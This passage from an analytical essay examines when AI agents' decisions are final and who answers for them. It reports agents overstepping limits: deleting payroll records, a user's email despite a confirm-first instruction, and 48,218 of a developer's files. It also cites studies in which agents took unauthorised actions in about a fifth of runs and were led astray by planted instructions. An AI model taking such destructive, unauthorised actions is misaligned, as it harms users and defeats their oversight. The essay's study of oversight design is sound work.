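So unchecked access gives an agent final authority only over decisions that the principal has assigned to it, and only if the principal knows, or has good reason to know, that nobody will review them. When the deletion agent misreads a date and deletes an active customer, it makes a wrong decision of the kind it was assigned to make, like an umpire who misses a tag. If it goes on to delete the payroll records, it is acting outside its assignment and, like the burglar, has power but no authority. The limits of an assignment will often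 be unclear because people assign tasks in ordinary language, and an instruction like "Clean up the database" could cover a great deal.

The comparison with the umpire also fails when an agent exceeds its authority. An umpire who tries to fine a spectator accomplishes nothing, because his power comes entirely from the rules and they don't give him that power. An agent's power comes from its tools, so it can delete the payroll records as effectively as the inactive accounts, and the deletion takes effect even if the agent had no authority to make it.

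### *Can You Undo It?*

A principal who wants to avoid making an agent's decision final by accident has to know what people could undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes that the developers and users of tools declare this before an agent acts. It sorts tool calls into five classes and suggests a limit for each class on what the agent may do alone.

| Class | What people can recover | Example | Suggested policy |
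|---|---|---|---|
| **R0: no effect** | Nothing outside has changed | Reading a database | The agent acts alone |
| **R1: restorable** | The exact earlier state | Recording a new version of a project's files | The agent acts, then tells someone |
| **R2: compensable** | An acceptable equivalent, at a limited and knowable cost | Creating a database table | The agent asks, or stays within an agreed budget |
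| **R3: hard to recover** | Possibly everything, but only with a person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | The agent asks every time |
| **R4: irreversible** | Nothing that would recall the effect or make up for it | Sending a message to outsiders | The agent never acts on its own |

A person can still authorise an action in R4. The class depends on the particular call as well as the tool, and the worst effect of a call determines its class. The software treats any call it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

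R1 requires exact restoration, which has three conditions. First, someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Second, the principal must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS deletion would fail the second condition, since only Railway could recover the data. The post attacking the software maintainer would fail the third, even if the website's owner had kept copies of it. An activity log might meet only the first, because it shows what a file used to contain without giving anyone the means to restore it.

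Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. They classified 333 of the tools as R0, which change nothing, and 115 (21.5%) as R4, which have irreversible effects. The irreversible tools are a majority of the 203 that change anything. These figures are shares of the tools listed, not of the actions agents take, and the classifications are drafts that the researchers made with AI assistance.

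Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His rating matched the registry for 75 tools, or 50.7%, and was higher for 67 and lower for six. The sample included all 31 tools listed in the registry as exactly restorable, but Sufi gave that rating to only two tools. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who would have to repair it, questions that the three conditions are supposed to settle.

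Both researchers acknowledge that the 50.7% does not measure accuracy. Sufi was a co-author, and he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. Two independent reviewers might agree more or less often. Still, a co-author with the definitions in front of him rarely agreed that an action was exactly restorable, so a company should probably be slow to assume it.

The labels that tool developers already attach under the Model Context Protocol are not a good substitute for the registry. Waghmare and Sufi could compare the two for 481 tools, and the labels implied a different class for 118 of them. Following the labels would have let the agent proceed without approval for 20 tools where the registry required it, and would have required approval for another 41 where the registry did not.

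Sorting actions in this way did not reduce requests for approval in Waghmare and Sufi's test. They took 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and counted how often different policies would have paused the agent. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, a simple policy of asking before any call that changes something would have paused it 1,895 times. Their own system, which also tracks whether an agent has read data that it could pass to outsiders, would have paused it 1,904 times. Both come to nearly 1.6 requests per run.

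The extra caution did help in the runs where someone had planted instructions to mislead the agent. In 29 of these, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their system would have paused before that action all 29 times, and the simple policy 18 times. But all 11 extra pauses came from treating the retrieval of a web page as a possible leak. Because the runs were recordings, they cannot show what a person would have answered or what the agent would have done next.

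### When undoing destroys something else

*Can You Undo It?* shows that reversing an agent's action can itself cause damage. Suppose an agent wrongly edits a shared report, and a colleague adds a paragraph before anyone notices. Waghmare and Sufi recreated this situation with small text files. Restoring the copy from before the agent's edit removed the mistake, but it also erased the colleague's later work in every test. A more careful method, which merged the versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they had changed different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it made no change and left the conflict unresolved.

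The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and removing the table to undo the agent's action destroyed the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so the undo passed the obvious test.

Reversing a decision can therefore itself be irreversible. It also tends to do more damage as time passes, because people build on the result of the original decision. If PocketOS had resumed work with its three-month-old backup and customers had entered new records, simply replacing the backup with the recovered database would have erased those records. Even if a company has 48 hours to undo a deletion, a clean reversal may no longer be possible by the end of that period.

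Whether closing a browser tab lost unsaved text also depended on the browser and the kind of text field, so no single label for "close tab" could be right in every case. When the researchers closed and reopened a tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three browsers.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these tests to check particular claims about recovery, so the results do not show how often recovery fails in general. They used small files and databases on their own machines, and did not test crashes, expired backups or two people writing at once. They also did not measure whether the classes prevent harm when a company adopts them. They conclude only that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone, and this conclusion is well supported.

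### An inbox, 48,000 files and a television series

Two months before the PocketOS deletion, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on social media how an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email, even though she had told it to confirm with her before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on. Yue knew what the agent was doing and had the authority to stop it, but the agent could act before she reached the computer. Like Lemkin, she had reserved the decision for herself, so the agent had the power to delete her email without having final authority over the decision.

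TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a September 2026 Reddit post in which a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared and no one else seems to have confirmed the story, but the account is unusually detailed. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian report, the developer had asked the agent to copy some files, then correct and test the copies without touching the originals. Ten of eleven such tasks went well. The last required rebuilding a test area containing 614 folders that were really pointers to his working files. While clearing the area, the agent followed the pointers and deleted the files.

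The agent deleted about 55,550 files, about 7,300 of which it was supposed to delete. Within the same two minutes it acted both inside and outside its authority, apparently believing throughout that it was doing the same thing. The deletion was too fast to stop, and the developer couldn't reverse it in his usual way. Git, which kept the history of his files, could still list thousands of their names, but the agent had deleted the stored contents. The agent itself reported the problem, telling the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

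An October 2026 story about an AI agent deleting a TV season shouldn't count as an established case of an agent's decision. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated a claim from sources of the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*. They said that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and concluded that a person had made the mistake and that no AI was involved. TV4 isn't a neutral party, but the claim that an agent did it rests on unnamed sources.

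The case is still a good example of irreversibility. The backup had failed, so the deletion was final no matter who was responsible. The raw footage survived, so the editors can make the series again, but they cannot restore the version they had. The premiere was set for 22 November, according to Prada (2026) in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, and has moved to 2027. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the broadcaster can obtain an equivalent but not the original, and only at a high cost.

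### How often agents take irreversible or unauthorised steps

Journalists tend to report disasters, so Anthropic's study is a better guide than the news to how common such decisions are. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents and used Claude to classify them. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

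The 0.8% figure is compatible with the registry in which more than a fifth of the tools are irreversible, because agents read files far more often than they send messages or delete things. It still amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. If irreversible calls were spread randomly across agents, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one. In reality they surely cluster, since an agent that answers customers' emails may take irreversible steps all day, while one that summarises documents may never take any.

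These numbers may also be imprecise. Claude often reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of oversight as upper limits. But Anthropic could not see into its customers' systems, where a person may have checked a message before it went out, or the whole task may have been a simulation. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually test work before releasing it. The percentages also do not show how many of the irreversible calls went ahead with nobody checking, which would be the most useful figure.

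Zhang and colleagues, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, measured how often agents exceed what their principals have authorised. They developed 44 documented cases into 286 tasks for their simulated workplace. For each task they specified the principal's instruction, what would count as completing it and which actions it did not authorise. In one task, the agent was told to diagnose a programming error with the help of an online forum. It found the correct fix, but it also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, a disclosure that nobody could take back.

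The researchers ran every task with four recent models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three different programs for running agents. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something it wasn't authorised to do. The rate varied from 10.5% for the best combination of model and program to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference, and the rate was almost the same, at 19.1%, in runs where the agent completed the task.

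On an ordinary day's tasks, an agent would probably overstep less often than the one time in five that Zhang and colleagues infer a user can expect. They built their tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped, put the agent under some pressure each time, and deliberately left the unauthorised action available. Their count is too low in one respect, because it includes only the unauthorised actions they had listed beforehand. The tasks were also short, with a limit of five minutes.

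The comparisons within the study are more informative than the overall rate. In 87 pairs of otherwise similar tasks, agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). In 91 other pairs, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would directly harm safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues did not test the effect of irreversibility, which is distinct from harm, but the result gives a principal little reason to hope that an agent will be much more careful when a mistake would be permanent.

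Agents can break a rule even after reading it. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long tasks in which they arrange care on behalf of patients. In 76% of runs, the agent read the guidance on when it needed consent. It still broke a permission rule in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of the runs in which it had not read the guidance. Some agents scheduled care without the patient's permission, and others sent out appointment details before the clinic had confirmed them. In the runs that achieved everything the task required, the first breach came at a median of 42% of the way through. Someone who reviewed only the finished work would have found the right results but would have been too late to stop a message sent much earlier.

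In Zhang and colleagues' study, agents consulted the principal before finishing in about a third of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the rest. Asking may have helped, or the agents that asked may have been more careful anyway. The principal was also a simulated user who refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas the people in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions they saw in permission prompts.

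## Does the power to reverse a decision make it the reviewer's act?

Suppose the company in the deletion example adds a reviewer. Each afternoon the agent lists the accounts it will delete at midnight, and an employee can strike any off the list. One day she sees the account of a customer who logged in last week. She leaves it on the list, and the agent deletes it at midnight. Some people would say she deleted the account herself, even though the agent selected it and made the tool call. If they are right, every decision a reviewer could have stopped is the reviewer's own.

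### The driver who never touches the wheel

The best support for this view comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1978 paper *The Problem of Action*, which tries to explain the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them. Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if it is under the person's guidance while it is happening, which means that she is ready and able to correct it. Many other philosophers counted a movement as an action if the right mental states, such as an intention, had caused it.

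Frankfurt's best-known example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. Gravity alone moves the car, and the driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. Frankfurt held that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so more or less effectively.

In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci calls this a passive form of control. He argues that it has to be passive because explaining action by control, and control by some further action, would be circular. He also denies that the driver must intend to coast. The driver may intend only to get home, and leave the car alone because coasting will get him there.

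The employee looks a lot like this driver. She knew what was about to happen, could have stopped it, and let it go on. She need not have wanted that customer's records gone, and may only have wanted to finish the list by five. Her inaction doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the driver did nothing either.

Frankfurt's two conditions amount to roughly four requirements for a reviewer. She needs to know what the agent is about to do. She needs enough time to respond, which nobody had in the PocketOS case. She also needs a working way to stop the agent, which Summer Yue lacked while she had only her phone. The fourth requirement, authority, doesn't always apply, since a thief can guide a stolen car without it. A reviewer needs authority when her way of stopping a decision depends on other people accepting her order, as a head umpire's does. An employee with a working stop button can stop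 the agent even without the company's permission, though she may be unwilling to if she would lose her job.

Frankfurt's argument does not cover a reviewer who can only undo a decision afterwards. Aguilar (2020), in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, stresses that guidance must occur at the same time as what it guides, and quotes Frankfurt's remark that nobody can guide an event "at a temporal distance". If the employee learns of a deletion the next morning, she may be able to restore the account, but she can no longer guide the deletion.

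*The Coast is Not Clear* (Carter, 2023) sets out the philosopher Alfred Mele's objections to both of Frankfurt's conditions. In the first, a mind-reading demon would paralyse the driver if he tried to intervene. The driver never tries, and Mele thinks he coasts just as purposively as he would without the demon, although he is not in a position to do anything else. In the second, a reckless driver has decided to keep coasting no matter what. Mele thinks he too coasts purposively, although he is not prepared to intervene.

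Carter answers the second objection by reading "prepared" as "able". Even a reckless driver might brake if he saw his family standing across the road, so in that sense he was prepared all along. If "prepared" means "willing", a conscientious reviewer guides the deletion that she wrongly lets through, while a colleague who has resolved to pass everything does not, and so avoids authorship by not caring. If it means "able", both of them guide it, but then anyone who knew they could have stopped a decision becomes its author, which is hard to accept.

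### Black and Jones

Frankfurt had already described another person who stands ready to intervene but never does, and had drawn what looks like the opposite conclusion. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black would rather not reveal this, so he waits to see what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were going to decide on something else, Black would force him to comply with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never has to intervene. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is exactly as morally responsible as he would have been without Black.

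Frankfurt argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet nobody would excuse him for that reason. In Frankfurt's view, Black's presence made no difference because everything happened as it would have without him. The employee's presence seems to have made no difference either. If she had been off sick that afternoon and nobody had replaced her, the agent would have deleted the same account at the same time.

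The case proves less about reviewers than it seems to. Frankfurt held that Black does not reduce Jones's responsibility, but he did not say that Black has none. More than one person can be fully responsible for the same act. Two burglars who carry a safe out together, for example, can each be fully responsible for the theft.

Another difference is that Black would intervene only to make sure that Jones acts, while the employee would intervene to prevent the deletion. The same thing happens whether or not Black steps in, but whether the customer keeps her records depends on what the employee does. An employee who wants the account gone and will delete it by hand if the agent doesn't would be a closer match to Black.

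In an example from *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer 1997), a learner steers a car with dual controls to the right. If she had shown any inclination to go elsewhere, the instructor would have turned the car to the right himself. Fischer says that the learner has guidance control, because she actually steers the car, but lacks regulative control, the power to make it go a different way. (His "guidance control" differs slightly from Frankfurt's "guidance", since Frankfurt's driver only has to be ready to steer.) The instructor's readiness to intervene doesn't make the learner's steering his own act. In the deletion example, the agent performs the act, as the learner does, and the employee has something closer to regulative control over whether a deletion goes ahead.

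### Can Frankfurt hold both views?

Di Nucci argues in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* that Frankfurt's 1969 and 1978 papers are incompatible. Frankfurt's attack on the principle works only if Jones would have done the same thing whether or not Black stepped in. In Di Nucci's version, Jones kills Smith. If Jones had been about to spare Smith, Black would have taken over Jones's brain, and Jones could not have prevented, adjusted or stopped what his body then did. On the 1978 account, Jones would not have been acting. Black would have killed Smith, using Jones as a policeman uses a baton. Jones could therefore have avoided killing Smith, and Frankfurt no longer has an example of someone who is responsible for an act he could not avoid.

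A defender of Frankfurt might suggest that Black intervene only briefly, grabbing the wheel just long enough to force Jones onto the right exit and then letting him drive the rest of the way. Di Nucci replies that Jones, who was heading elsewhere, would turn back. Black would then have to keep correcting him, which amounts to taking over. If Black instead only kept watch in case Jones turned back, he would be an onlooker again, and we would hold Jones responsible.

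For the deletion agent, this argument implies only that if the employee adds an account to the list and the agent has no way to leave it out, that deletion is hers. It doesn't cover cases where she leaves the agent alone. Di Nucci touches on this only in a footnote about the case where Black never steps in. He suggests that, on the guidance view, Black takes part even then, because he can still intervene in what Jones does, correct it or inhibit it.

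The footnote raises a real difficulty for Frankfurt. He set Black aside because Black never had to intervene, but the coasting driver never had to intervene either. If being ready to intervene is enough to make the car's movement the driver's doing, Frankfurt needs to explain why it isn't enough for Black. The obvious reason is that the driver is in charge of a car, whereas Black is watching another man make his own decision.

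### Guiding a car and guiding another agent

Frankfurt used guidance to explain a creature's own movements, and he thought very simple creatures could have it. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11*, a set of notes for a philosophy course, illustrates this with his spider example. A spider that scuttles across its web is acting, but if someone picks it up and moves it across, the movement is something that happens to it. Frankfurt thought the contrast is the same in people, so it cannot depend on faculties that spiders lack.

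But Frankfurt also needed to say whose guidance it is, which he treated as a separate problem from explaining what guidance is. When the light fades, a person's pupils dilate, guided by some process in her body but not by her. As *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* points out, a web also guides the spider that walks on it, and a road guides a driver. Nobody would call the journey the road's act.

This problem hardly arises for the driver on the hill, because nothing else guides the car. Gravity moves it but never corrects its course, whereas an AI agent corrects its own. If a deletion fails because the database is busy, the agent can read the error message and try again. Frankfurt defined purposive behaviour by this sort of compensating adjustment. The employee may not know that the first attempt failed. The agent is ready to fix whatever keeps it from finishing the list, while she is ready to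 correct mistakes in the list itself.

Aguilar also notes that a person can be separated in space or time from an object she guides, but normally not from her own action. The employee is asleep when the agent deletes the account, which suggests that the deletion is not her action in the way that striking out a name would have been. This isn't decisive, since people often do things through tools and other people. A person who sets a timer to switch on the sprinklers waters the garden, even if she is asleep when the water comes on.

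But the person with the sprinklers set the timer. Frankfurt's driver likewise chose to get into the car and decided where to go. If the employee wrote the 24-month rule, started the agent and then watched it work, the deletions are partly her doing because she set the task, and they would be even if she had no way to stop them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm gives people a similar role when he describes automated cars as exercising agency under human supervision. A reviewer who only checks a list that others ordered has contributed to the deletion only by not objecting.

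Her silence might make her answerable for not stopping the deletion, a joint author of it with the agent, or its only author. It is hard to believe that she is the only author, because she did not order the deletion or select the account, and she could not tell a manager why the agent had picked this customer rather than another. A reviewer becomes the sole author only when she takes over, as Black would have taken over Jones.

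Joint authorship is more plausible, but it seems to require some contribution beyond being able to object. If the agent had marked the account as doubtful and she had told it to go ahead, her decision would have been part of the deletion. The design of the checkpoint also matters. Under a "needs approval" setting, the tool call waits until someone says yes, whereas the accounts on the midnight list are deleted unless someone says no. A company could also treat the list as a proposal, with no decision made until the employee signs it. The decision would then be hers because she had signed, not because she could have refused. In law, too, a principal must accept an act to ratify it afterwards, and the power to reject it is not enough.

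### A duty to look

Nobody hired Black to watch Jones. If Black had been Jones's probation officer, with a duty to prevent the killing, and had simply watched, we would blame him severely for failing in that duty. But the killing would still be Jones's act.

How much a reviewer has to answer for depends on whether he could have reversed the decision. Fischer describes a man on a beach, John, who sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to help. Unknown to John, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer thinks John is responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save the child.

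A duty to act does not change this. Fischer discusses Alison McIntyre's example of a ranger whose job is to stop a forest fire by lighting a backfire, a smaller fire that burns the timber in the larger fire's path. The ranger does nothing out of laziness, but he could not have lit the backfire anyway, because his petrol has leaked away and his matches are in a puddle. Both philosophers hold that he is not responsible for failing to stop the fire, although he neglected his duty.

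In McIntyre's other version, the petrol and matches are fine, but a neurologist is monitoring the ranger's thoughts and would change his mind if he seriously considered lighting the backfire. The ranger again decides by himself to do nothing. This time he seems responsible for the fire's spread, even though the neurologist would never have let him act. McIntyre explains this by saying that the ranger would have stopped the fire if he had decided to and tried. Fischer agrees about the cases but explains them by the control the ranger actually exercised over his failure to act, setting aside the intervention that never happened.

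An employee who ignores an account listed by mistake is like one of these rangers, depending on her software. If striking out the name would have saved the account, she is responsible for failing to save it. If the software had stopped sending her corrections to the agent, she is responsible only for not trying. The company can criticise her equally in both cases for how she did her job, but it should not say that the customer lost her records because of the employee's laziness if they were going to disappear anyway.

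Someone who has a duty to act can also be responsible for not acting, even without the relevant knowledge. In an example by Randolph Clarke, which Fischer also discusses, Sam promises to babysit and forgets. A mad scientist would have stopped him if he had been about to remember, but he never was. Clarke holds Sam responsible for not turning up, because his absence depended on his forgetting and he is responsible for having forgotten. Similarly, an employee who forgets to open the list is responsible for not stopping a deletion she didn't know about, because it was her job to look.

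She did not guide that deletion, however, since Frankfurt's driver has to be watching the road, or at least ready to notice it. A reviewer can therefore be answerable for a decision she did not guide, so her being answerable is no evidence that the act was hers. The reverse can also happen. A visitor who happens to see the list on a screen may know about the mistake and be able to reach the keyboard. We might well blame him for not speaking up, but he has not neglected a job, and the company could not discipline him as it could the employee.

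Some organisations go further and make a person answer for everything that happens under her command. A ship's captain may have to account for a collision that happened while she was asleep, even if she could not have prevented it. Being accountable under such a rule does not mean that she was steering the ship.

### Authors and editors

In *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), the political philosopher Philip Pettit distinguished two ways people can control their government. Citizens together have authorial control through elections, because they indirectly help to determine which laws and policies get made. They exercise editorial control over laws and policies that others have made by contesting decisions in courts or before an ombudsman. Pettit thought a democracy needs both, since a majority can use its authorial control to ignore a minority's interests. Editorial control gives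 each objector a fair hearing but not a veto, so she may still lose.

This contrast describes the employee's position better than Frankfurt's driver does. The employee is like a newspaper editor who lets a false story through. The editor did not write the story, but readers can fairly ask both her and the reporter how it got into print. They would still consider the reporter its author, even though the editor could have cut it.

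Editors also influence work that they leave alone, because reporters learn what their editor will cut and stop writing it. The employee could have this kind of influence if the company used her corrections to revise the agent's instructions, so that accounts like those she had struck off no longer appeared on the list. Otherwise, she controls only the accounts in front of her, and tomorrow's list may contain the same mistakes.

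The employee has more power than Pettit's citizens in one respect, because she can strike off an account without persuading anyone. Pettit was also asking how people can avoid living under a power they cannot check, not who performed a particular act, so his contrast alone cannot settle authorship. But it makes the argument from the coasting car much less appealing. We can agree that the employee had control over the outcome, perhaps even decisive control, without saying that she deleted the account.

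### Leaving a deletion in place

If someone else can reverse an agent's decision, the agent lacks final authority over it. The agent may select an account, but the employee has final authority as long as she can strike the account off the list or restore it afterwards. If she knows, or ought to know, about a mistake, she can also be asked to justify leaving it uncorrected.

Suppose the employee misses work on Monday, nobody checks the list, and at midnight the agent deletes the wrong account. The company can restore a deleted account for 48 hours. When she learns of the mistake on Tuesday morning, she has neither deleted the account nor neglected the list, since she was absent. But if she leaves the account deleted, from then on the customer's records are missing partly because of her. If the customer needs an old invoice on Wednesday and cannot get it, she has to answer for that in a way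 she does not have to answer for the deletion. When the backup expires on Wednesday night, her decision to leave the account deleted is the last one anyone has made about it.

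## Whose act is the outcome once review is removed?

Suppose the company dismisses the employee who read the midnight list and stops keeping backups. The agent still selects the accounts and makes the tool calls, so it deletes them in the ordinary causal sense. But a customer who has lost ten years of invoices wants someone to answer for the loss, and an agent can't do that. The person most likely to answer for it is whoever set the agent to work with no way to catch or undo its mistakes, even if that person did nothing on the night of the deletion.

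### Loosening the rule and removing the reviewer

Starting from case 1, the company can give the agent more freedom in two ways. It can drop the 24-month rule but keep the employee (case 3), or keep the rule but remove the employee and the backups (case 2).

In case 3 the company lets the agent choose the goal. The agent may decide to clear out small accounts, old ones, or ones that generate complaints, but the company can still overrule it. In case 2 the company still wants to delete only inactive accounts. An agent that deletes an active one has failed to do what the company wanted, but its decision about that customer's account is final.

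Suppose the agent deletes 40,000 accounts, 200 of which were active. If the employee catches nine mistakes in ten, 20 customers lose their records instead of the 200 who would without her. The agent makes 200 mistakes either way, and removing her only changes how many of them last. If the rule were loosened to "delete whichever accounts you choose", none of the 200 deletions would count as a mistake, because none would break the company's instruction, but the same customers would still lose their records if nobody stepped in.

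In case 3, the company can't tell the customers that the agent disobeyed. In case 2, it can truthfully say so, but it then has to explain why it left itself no way to put things right.

### One faulty field, four cases

We can compare the four cases by supposing that the same data error occurs in each. Two and a half years ago, an update to the company's phone app stopped the app from recording logins. As a result, 200 customers who use only the app have a "last login" date more than 24 months old, although they all logged in last week. The agent reads the date, compares it correctly with today's and deletes the accounts. In cases 3 and 4, we also suppose that the agent itself decided to get rid of dormant accounts and relies on the same field.

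| | Is it a mistake? | Who could have prevented the loss? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1: 24-month rule, with review** | Yes, the deletions break the rule | The app team, or the employee by striking off or restoring the accounts | The app team for the field, and the employee if she overlooked clear signs or left the accounts deleted |
| **Case 2: 24-month rule, no review** | Yes, for the same reason | The app team, or the manager who launched the agent | The app team for the field, and the manager for leaving no way back |
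| **Case 3: free choice, with review** | Not under the instruction, but the agent got its own facts wrong | The app team, or the employee | The manager for leaving the choice open, the app team for the field, and the employee as in case 1 |
| **Case 4: free choice, no review** | As in case 3 | The app team, or the manager | The manager for both the open choice and the lack of a way back, and the app team for the field |

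The company's rule is about logins, not the field that records them, so the deletions in cases 1 and 2 are wrong even though the agent read the field correctly. Similarly, when a judge relies on a forged document, the ruling is wrong but the judge may not be at fault. Even in cases 3 and 4, the agent didn't do what it intended, because it meant to pick dormant accounts and picked busy ones.

The employee's review in case 1 may be less useful than it seems. If her list shows only the faulty date, all 200 accounts will seem inactive to her too. She might notice that some of these customers paid an invoice last week, but only if the list includes payments. Her power to restore accounts is more useful here, because customers who can't log in will complain, and she can then restore their accounts even if nobody predicted the error.

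The agent does not appear in the table's last column. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* gives three conditions for moral responsibility: someone caused the act, is a moral agent, and had a relevant duty. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop meets the first condition but not the second, though we might hold her parent responsible. The deletion agent is in much the same position as the child. The manager is a moral agent and has duties to the customers, but he didn't select any of the accounts. Philosophers disagree about whether launching the agent is enough to make him responsible for what it did.

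### Sparrow's bomber

A responsibility gap is a harm for which we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible, because nobody controlled the machine that caused it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, when writing about machines that learn. As *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* summarises the problem, we cannot blame the machine, because something people programmed does not seem to be a moral agent, and we cannot blame the people if they could not foresee what it would do after it had learned.

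Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagined a pilotless aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considered three candidates for responsibility and rejected each.

The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the buyers have taken on that risk. And a system that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer knew there was a risk when he sent the aircraft, but his orders didn't determine what it attacked. Sparrow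 argued that the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible.

The only remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. Sparrow thought that we can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and that we can punish it only if it can suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy, or to remorse if we had punished the wrong one. He didn't expect machines to meet this condition. He compared them to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but don't understand what they do well enough to deserve punishment. Since he also held that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, he concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

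Unlike the 200 deletions, the bombing in Sparrow's case was not a mistake. He stipulated that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and that the machine knew what it was doing and had reasons for it. He compared weapons that are merely unpredictable to long-range artillery. Shells sometimes land off target, and the officer who decides to fire accepts that risk and is responsible if they kill someone else. The faulty login field is much more like a stray shell than like the bombing, so on Sparrow's own comparison the manager who launched the agent is responsible for the 200 deletions. The agent would resemble the bomber only if it knew the customers were active and deleted their accounts anyway, perhaps because it had calculated that they cost more in support than they paid.

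Even for that sort of case, Sparrow's conclusion seems to conflict with his argument. If it is wrong to deploy a weapon because nobody can answer for what it does, then an officer who deploys one has done wrong, and we can blame him for it. Sparrow could reply that this is blame for the deployment and not for the deaths. He would be right that nobody should convict the officer of a massacre he neither ordered nor expected. But the officer's decision to send a machine he could not control is still part of the reason the soldiers died.

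Sparrow also assumed that if an act is the machine's own, nobody else can be responsible for it. That is doubtful even when a person acts. A club owner who hires a doorman he knows to be violent shares responsibility for the beatings, even though the doorman chooses whom to hit.

Sparrow did foresee pressure to remove review. He expected combat to become too fast for human approval, and enemies to attack the communication links that approval depends on. Once one country had weapons that worked without human approval, others would have a strong incentive to follow. He also saw that a person who makes the final decision may depend on a machine for the facts. A fighter pilot who fires at an icon marked as hostile relies on the system that drew the icon, much as the employee relies on the dates in her list.

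### Nyholm's bank robbers

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, replied that Sparrow and others treat these machines as far more independent than they are. An automated car pursues a goal and follows rules, but someone else chose the goal, and someone supervises the car and can stop it or take over. Nyholm therefore describes the car's agency as collaborative. He illustrates this with a small child who rakes leaves because a parent told it to, while the parent watches to make sure it does the job properly. A child playing with its toys acts on its own, even if a parent is watching, but the parent and child do the raking together, although the child does most of the work.

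When such a partnership does something wrong, responsibility must fall on the partner capable of bearing it. Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank on the adult's initiative. The adult supervises and would step in if necessary. We hold the adult responsible even though the child carries the gun and does most of the robbing.

This fits case 1 well. But in case 2 nobody can stop the agent or take over from it, so it doesn't meet Nyholm's definition of supervised agency. Much of his argument still applies. An adult who planned the robbery, gave the child the gun and waited in another town would be no less responsible than one who stood in the doorway. If the child shot a cashier against the adult's instructions, we would hold the adult responsible for that too, because he had armed a child and left.

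The company can also supervise the agent between runs, even if it can't interrupt one. Nyholm counts this as a kind of control. His examples include engineers who update a car's software when they dislike how it drives, and officers who stop using a robot that performs badly. The company can repair the login field or take away the deletion tool before the agent runs again. If it does neither, and the agent deletes another 300 active accounts the following week, the company has much less excuse for those than for the first 200. But this kind of supervision can't be the reason anyone is responsible for the first run.

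Another of Nyholm's arguments does apply to the first run. He points out that someone who chooses to use dangerous equipment that she knows runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does, even though she can't predict or control it. Her responsibility doesn't depend on being able to stop the equipment or on collaborating with it. Nyholm infers that unpredictability alone never creates a responsibility gap, and that for a gap to arise, the machine would also have to be an agent in some significant sense.

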